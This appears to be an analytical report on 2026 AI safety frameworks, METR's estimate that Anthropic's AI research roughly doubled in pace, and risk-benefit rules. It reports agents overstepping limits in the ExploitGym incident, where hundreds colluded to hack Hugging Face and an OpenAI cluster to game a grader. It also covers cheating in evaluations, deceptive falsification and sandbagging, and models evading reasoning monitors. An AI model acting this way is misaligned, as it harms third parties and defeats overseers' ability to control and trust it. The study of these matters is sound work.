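The second route is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where "sustained" means over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This route matters because research can speed up substantially before AI fully automates it, as METR (2026) pointed out in a review of Anthropic's previous risk report.

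Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a company spends a year using three times as much computing power to train its models and finds methods that use that power three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, and because the gains multiply, the total is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

If computing still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold. That is three years' worth of improvements in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling the output of new methods takes more than tripling their work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

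new methods per year ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

If output grows with the square root of labour and computing for experiments stays the same, tripling output requires nine times the labour. This result depends heavily on the square root. If experiments matter more than labour, researchers need an even bigger boost. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress required a four- to ninefold increase in labour at the start, and perhaps requires a tenfold increase now, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

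In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to exclude cases where AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant because something else is slowing it down. Its reason was that progress might well continue at the same pace. The company wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. It admits that it has struggled to turn this idea into something it can measure.

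Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to make a strong case that even their own staff, with full access, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Developers would also need to show that the model was unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic notes that by then AI might be doing much of the analysis behind such arguments, so people would have to consider whether the AI had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems.

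Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI does on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), similar to the levels for self-driving cars. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

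The rise is striking, but Claude itself did the rating. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Both copies could make the same mistakes. The share of work may also be a poor measure of the effect on progress, since a few decisions about which experiments to run may matter more than hundreds of routine tasks.

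### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the second route comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff and was at the company from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not test the unreleased models themselves.

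The evaluators mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that the company's models had climbed the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

| What METR estimated | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
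| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The second row matters more than the interval in the first. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. METR found that most of the other assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. The index data alone are therefore consistent with anything from hardly any acceleration to almost a tripling.

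METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker in the comparison than they are. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for acceleration.

A slow start could have a similar effect. If the earlier rate had been 36% higher than METR estimated, recent progress would be 1.4 times that rate instead of 1.9 times. METR noted that Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025. This matters for the threshold because Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, but METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025.

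Scores for unreleased models strengthened the case that progress had accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could still believe there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with ordinary progress before and after. The internal models that followed stayed on the faster trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An evaluator who relied on public releases would have noticed the acceleration later, if at all.

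Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Their evidence went beyond the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

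### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can progress faster because it has more money, more computers or more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

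In interviews about how AI helps, one researcher recalled that colleagues used to skip some experiments because programming each one took a day or two. With AI writing the code, they tried far more ideas.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The average is close to Cotra's estimate that doubling the pace of progress takes about a tenfold boost to labour, but the agreement may be a coincidence. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the staff who reply to such a poll may be the most enthusiastic users.

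The 80% figure also affects what "twice as fast" means. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI supplied 80% of that 0.9 increase, other factors supplied 0.18, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. AI would then be speeding up research by a factor of 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. A company could therefore be progressing at double its historical rate even if AI alone sped it up by well under a factor of two.

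It is harder to judge whether the pace will rise further. If AI makes research faster, better AI arrives sooner and may speed up research again. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. But in Cotra's model, faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace at its new level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A bottleneck could still exist, because some limits may appear only when research gets close to them.

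### Just under two, or about two?

Anthropic had addressed the same question in August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the public version of its answer, that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

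METR's argument is stronger. The public wording may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold. A difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

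These two findings are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. In October, METR still found that AI could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. People chose the experiments and could see what their tools were doing. But the acceleration had shortened the time before that might change, and staff described "signs of life" in more autonomous work.

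Cotra, who had no part in the assessment and was giving a personal opinion, went further and concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself told investors in its share offering filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The evidence doesn't show whether the factor is above or below two. The threshold can still be useful if the company treats it as Anthropic treated the weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4, when it added protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. By that standard, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval up to 2.8 is enough to act on. The other conditions give little reason to wait, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and METR's best guess was that it explained most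 of it.

### Evidence that people still set the pace

Results on tests of research judgement are much less dramatic. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

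These results suggest that models were not ready to replace Anthropic's researchers in late 2026. They are much weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, because AI can speed up a project without contributing any of the ideas. In a ten-week project, people might spend eight weeks writing code and setting up experiments, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI cut the eight weeks to one, the project would take three weeks, making it more than three times as fast. Even if AI cut the eight weeks to zero, the other two would remain, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

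The acceleration should level off if models stay poor at choosing what to try, but better judgement would remove that limit. Tests of judgement are therefore a useful second warning, and evaluators should worry more if models start to pass them while overall progress is still accelerating. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. But the term is used loosely there, to include AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could be a major factor in Google's progress in this sense even if that progress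 were no faster than before. More frequent releases don't prove that progress is faster either, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

AI may contribute a great deal at a company whose overall pace stays constant. Anthropic excluded this case from its threshold in July. But if a shortage of computing power, for instance, were hiding AI's contribution, the company's index would rise steadily and trigger no warning. The pace could then jump as soon as the company got more computers, even if its models were no better at research than the month before.

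## When does a model's conduct make the same capability more worrying?

Two models with the same scores on every capability test can still call for different decisions, because the harm a model does also depends on how often it oversteps its instructions, what it has access to when it does, and whether anyone notices in time.

Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 jobs a month, and half of the agent's attempts to break out of its restricted environment succeed. If it tries once in every 10,000 jobs, it makes ten attempts and escapes five times. Monitoring that stops four in five escapes leaves one serious incident a month. A second agent with the same skill tries once in every 1,000 jobs, so it escapes fifty times and the same monitoring leaves ten incidents. The company would be safer running the first agent without monitoring, which would leave five. The harm from each incident also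 depends on access, since an agent that escapes into an empty network does much less damage than one that finds the passwords to the company's servers.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that work inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into three parts:

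- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the company's safeguards?

"Motive" is close to what evaluators elsewhere call propensity. It does not require a long-term plan or any ill will.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed AI agents' capabilities using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own systems. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

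METR based its view of motive largely on real incidents and gave little weight to propensity benchmarks. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. The list covers only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way.

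The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic defeated the existing monitoring with modest effort. METR still thought that defeating it would be very hard for the models of the time, because they needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, and monitors could read that reasoning.

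METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The main obstacle was therefore the agents' lack of ability. As models improve and this obstacle weakens, safety depends more on the agents' conduct and on the company's ability to stop them.

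The companies had some influence over what METR published. They could redact unpublished information or leave the exercise without any announcement, though they had no right to approve the final report. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central to its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

METR published those findings in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI was running a difficult hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents involved in the incident were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% were copies of Sol.

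On July 8, agents began leaving messages for one another in software they shared. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, used login details they found exposed online, and exploited unknown flaws to get into the company's servers. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Staff discovered what had happened after a security alert on July 19.

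The agents seem to have been trying mainly to pass the test. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the correct answers without solving the tasks. But according to their written reasoning, they expected a grader to check how they had obtained the answers, and they hoped to find information about that grader in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier.

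Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn about the grader, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, but the difference may be small because the two motives often overlapped. The counts are also rough, because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the agents and people did not check its work closely. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

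Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part, and one dropped a plan to email a stranger after another agent objected, but most carried on. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did so.

Cooperation also made the agents more capable. Some sacrificed their own chances of passing to run experiments that would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Testing one agent in isolation would not have revealed this gain, because it depended on how the agents behaved towards one another.

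### Requirements that begin in training

When this happened, OpenAI had not rated any model Critical, the level for which its framework reserved the strictest safeguards during development. The incident also took place inside the company, so a test before public release could not have prevented it.

The same models would probably have behaved much better as public products. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. The tests had run with fewer safeguards so that staff could see what the models could do, and this created some of the danger.

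One OpenAI team had noticed earlier signs in late May, when agents messaged each other and gained forbidden access to the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant these signs were. Staff later examined a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

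OpenAI has since extended its requirements to earlier stages of development. Its update on the pace of model development says that the company now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, even if nobody plans to release the model. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

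OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Models also practise ignoring instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This training aims to change motive, whereas monitoring and isolation reduce opportunity. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the incident, criticises the company because it tends to describe measures against the symptoms of misalignment as if they reduced misalignment itself. Both kinds of measure are useful, but stopping an agent 100 times does not make it more trustworthy. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

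### Measuring conduct

OpenAI turned the incident into a test. Staff took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added targets in the surrounding systems that a model could attack to get the answer by cheating. According to OpenAI's September 1 announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these off-limits targets in 56% of runs when tested without its production safeguards. Astra did not attack them in any run. Sol's rate is 55.4% in the system card and 48% in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, so the figure probably depends on the test's settings or version.

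The system card from OpenAI includes several other comparisons:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked off-limits targets during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
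| Seriously overstepped in replayed coding tasks from inside OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row is the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had both models continue from the same point. Its monitor flagged 73 serious lapses by Sol and 34 by Astra. In one lapse, Astra found a secret key while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read messages without asking.

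Even a rate of 0.063% would produce about 630 serious lapses in a million tasks. Halving the rate reduces total harm only if the more capable model does less than twice as much damage per lapse and people do not give it many more tasks.

Models from developers other than OpenAI also misbehave. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. The institute counts an action as cheating if a model uses it as a shortcut to its goal and it is outside the task's scope or against the rules. Examples in CyberScoop's account include searching the internet for solutions, attacking unrelated systems and probing the evaluation software for the answer. When users challenged the models about their cheating, fewer than half of the models said that breaking the rules was wrong.

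The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the hacking tests, based on 475 runs per model. The small differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

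Sol's cheating rate was 12.6% in the British tests and more than four times that in OpenAI's test with planted targets. How often a model cheats depends on how hard the tasks are, what shortcuts are available and what its instructions say, so neither figure is Sol's true rate.

Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to misbehave in the British institute's simulated hacking tests, where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

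### Better scores, less informative reasoning

Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read this text for signs of misconduct. Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

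These results show what Astra could do when told to, but they do not establish that it hides anything in normal use. OpenAI also found no evidence of secret messages concealed in innocent-looking reasoning. But Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and the British institute's results suggest that the length of task it can manage this way has grown about tenfold. This weakens METR's argument in the spring that models would find it very hard to defeat monitoring, which relied on their need to reason in writing.

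The decline also affects how to interpret the conduct scores, because OpenAI relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour in the replayed coding tasks. Suppose each model had 100 serious lapses, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's but only 40 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning revealed less. Astra's rate would appear to be half of Sol's even though its conduct was no better. Nobody has shown that this happened, and OpenAI says very destructive actions are usually obvious without the reasoning. The test with planted targets avoids the problem because an attack on one is visible in the model's actions.

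OpenAI warns that if future models show similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misconduct. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, was "very worried" that Astra was already deliberately underperforming in safety work.

### Can good conduct justify a release?

OpenAI argues that a model's own alignment is the main protection against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an extra layer. It therefore judged that Astra's better conduct outweighed the loss of monitorability, and was confident in releasing it. Staff wrote two of the tests, on refusals and warnings, after Astra finished training, so the model could not have learned the answers to those tests during training.

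*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique posted on LessWrong, replies that Astra may have recognised the tests, since the planted targets were unusual and Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half the runs. It adds that Astra improved most in tests that resembled the Hugging Face incident and less in more realistic work. It concludes that OpenAI may have trained away particular kinds of misconduct without fixing the underlying problem.

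The table is consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one. Rates can fall furthest where they start high, and the realistic tests included ambiguous situations in which even a careful person might make mistakes. Recognising a test also does not always improve a model's conduct. According to the critique, Sol reasoned about grading in nearly every run with planted targets and still attacked them more than half the time. A model might even behave worse because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real. The British institute could not tell how much this explained Astra's attacks in its simulations.

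OpenAI tried to account for test recognition in the replayed coding tasks. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious lapses than Sol. This is useful evidence against the critique, but it does not rule out cases where a model recognised the test without writing that it had.

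Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Despite this improvement, Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Apollo had only three days to test the model and Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated.

Apollo's caution seems right, because evaluators can find misconduct more easily than they can rule it out, as with dangerous abilities. A good score should therefore count towards a release only if other safeguards would limit the damage if the score is misleading. Restricted access and isolated computers can do that even when evaluators learn little from a model's reasoning. How much protection is enough depends on where the model will be used. The same scores might justify offering it as a coding assistant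 with access to one customer's project, but not giving it control of the systems that train its successors.

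## How are the benefits of a more capable model weighed against its risks?

No safeguard removes all the risk, so a developer that releases a dangerous model accepts some chance of harm in return for the model's benefits. For example, an agent that is better at finding software flaws earns money for its developer and saves customers time. It can also make the public safer if engineers use it to repair software before criminals attack.

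The benefits of a more capable model go to different groups. Revenue goes to the company deciding whether to accept the risk, and the time saved goes to its customers. Repaired software protects hospital patients who have never heard of the model, but the same patients would suffer if a criminal gang used the model to attack that software before it was repaired. A safety gain is a better reason than revenue for accepting the risk, because it benefits the people who bear that risk.

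### Which benefits count

OpenAI's written process leaves out all three kinds of benefit. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers four things when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient: how capable the model is, what harm it could cause, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. The framework does not allow more risk for a very useful model. Similarly, under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until it adds more safeguards.

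OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) predicts that some of the most transformative benefits of AI will come from the same capabilities the company tracks as dangerous. OpenAI treats this as a reason to build safeguards early, and doesn't subtract the benefits from the risk.

Benefits can still influence the decision informally. The advisory group tries to recommend measures that disrupt the company's plans as little as possible, and the leaders who make the final decision know what the company would lose from a delay. Deciding what level of risk is "acceptable" is also hard without considering the benefits. Airline passengers, for example, accept a small risk of a crash because flying is useful.

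Anthropic's policy requires each of its risk reports to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and the February 2026 text specifies benefits "to the world". That wording covers value to users and safety gains, but not revenue for its own sake. Revenue still matters indirectly, because Anthropic also counts its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. It believes this ability depends on staying among the leading developers, which takes a lot of money.

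### A fixed limit or a comparison

OpenAI requires the remaining risk to be below a fixed limit, however useful the model is. A developer could instead weigh the risk against the benefit and accept more risk if the benefit is large enough.

Suppose a fixed limit allows 3 units of expected harm. A model that brings 100 units of benefit and 4 of harm would exceed that limit but pass a test that compares benefit with harm. A model that brings 1 unit of benefit and 2 of harm would be within the limit, though it does more harm than good. A fixed limit can therefore block a very valuable model, while a comparison sets no ceiling on risk as long as the benefits grow too.

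Comparisons are also easier to get wrong. A company can count its customers and ask how much time they save, but it can only guess at the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic's estimate of the risk from new biological weapons, for example, spanned a factor of 400. With a range that wide, someone who wants to release a model can usually find a plausible risk estimate that the benefits outweigh.

### How Anthropic changed its rule

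Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked much like a fixed limit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the new policy with version 2.2. Anthropic had described version 2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

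A footnote in the old policy contained an exception, which in the original 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it so that it might weaken its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

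Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what all developers do, so one company that stops may only let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic added that responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

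The company also doubted that it could meet the old policy's higher standards alone. In its February announcement, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

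Williams and Freund write that the old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because the declaration could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

The new policy requires a risk-benefit determination instead. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses how much risk remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company also made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

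- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models until it does.
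- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" once it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors in November that it might imminently meet this threshold, so the first two commitments could soon matter. But the first would probably not apply for long, if at all, because OpenAI and Google are close competitors.

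Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that none of the three cases covers the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic has since clarified that it may also pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It therefore remains free to pause or continue in the situation Mowshowitz describes, which is the one the new policy was written for.

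### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Anthropic's explanation recalled that in almost every conversation about the subject, the company's employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited the commenter to hold the company to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, wrote that people should now accept that he was right to call the policy "empty", according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*.

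Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends the change. Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that any change is bad. He argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that not every change should be hard. He accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but points out that rigid ones can go out of date because AI changes so fast.

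Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied the details. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that describes a high risk and then justifies a release is not. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and an exception in a footnote would have let it avoid doing so. They thought openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and using the exception, because the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding.

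The footnote shows that the promise to pause was never unconditional, but people who trusted what the staff told them had good reason to feel misled. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the pause was binding.

The change also left every existing safeguard in place, including those Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, but it made stronger security against state-backed thieves a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

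Mowshowitz's main objection is that nothing in the new policy automatically stops a release. According to him, Karnofsky thinks it helps that a risk report cannot block anything, because its writers then have less reason to shade their conclusions. That may well make the reports more honest, and Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of them, was grateful for the August report, which disclosed several embarrassing failures. But the reports protect people only if someone acts on the findings.

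Williams and Freund also argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since done so. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes that developers test their models for four kinds of risk, publish the results, and release a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic adds that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI.

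### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework also contains an exception for competitors. If another developer develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and may then make the change only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
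- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI introduced it. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in one respect, because OpenAI must confirm that a competitor already has such a model, while Anthropic's exception could apply when a competitor was about to cross a threshold.

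The third condition is weaker than it sounds, because it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to a competitor's. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of misuse attempts and a competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 55% and still be more protective. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but if most attackers would use the competitor's model instead, OpenAI could argue that weakening its filters would hardly increase overall risk. How much the clause permits therefore depends on whether "overall risk" includes harm that would have happened anyway.

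### All the harm, or only the added harm?

Absolute risk is all the harm that could come from a model, while marginal risk is only the part that other models would not have caused anyway. An example with invented figures shows how much the choice between these two measures can matter. Suppose a developer can release a new agent to everyone (open release) or give it to vetted users first (staged access), while a competitor already offers a similar agent to anyone.

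| | Open release | Staged access |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 7 |
| Harm | 12 | 2 |
| Harm that would happen anyway through the competitor's model | 9 | 1.5 |
| Benefit minus all harm | −2 | 5 |
| Benefit minus added harm | 7 | 6.5 |

With the same model, attackers and safeguards, the better release option depends on which harm the developer counts. If it counts all the harm, open release does more harm than good and staged access is clearly better, but open release comes out slightly ahead if it counts only the added harm.

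Critics object that this reasoning makes rising risk seem normal. The competitor can make the same argument. If 9 of the 12 units of harm from its agent would also happen anyway, each company takes responsibility for only 3. Together they account for 6 of the 24 units of harm that people do with the two agents, and neither counts the other 18.

The problem also builds up because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five releases in a row each add 3 units, the total rises by 15, even though no single decision adds more than 3.

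The usual reply is that a company achieves little by holding back alone, and the same figures support this. If one company switches to staged access, total harm falls only from 24 units to 21.5, because most attackers move to the other company's agent.

| | Total benefit | Total harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release openly | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| One releases openly, the other uses staged access | 17 | 21.5 | −4.5 |
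| Both use staged access | 14 | 4 | 10 |

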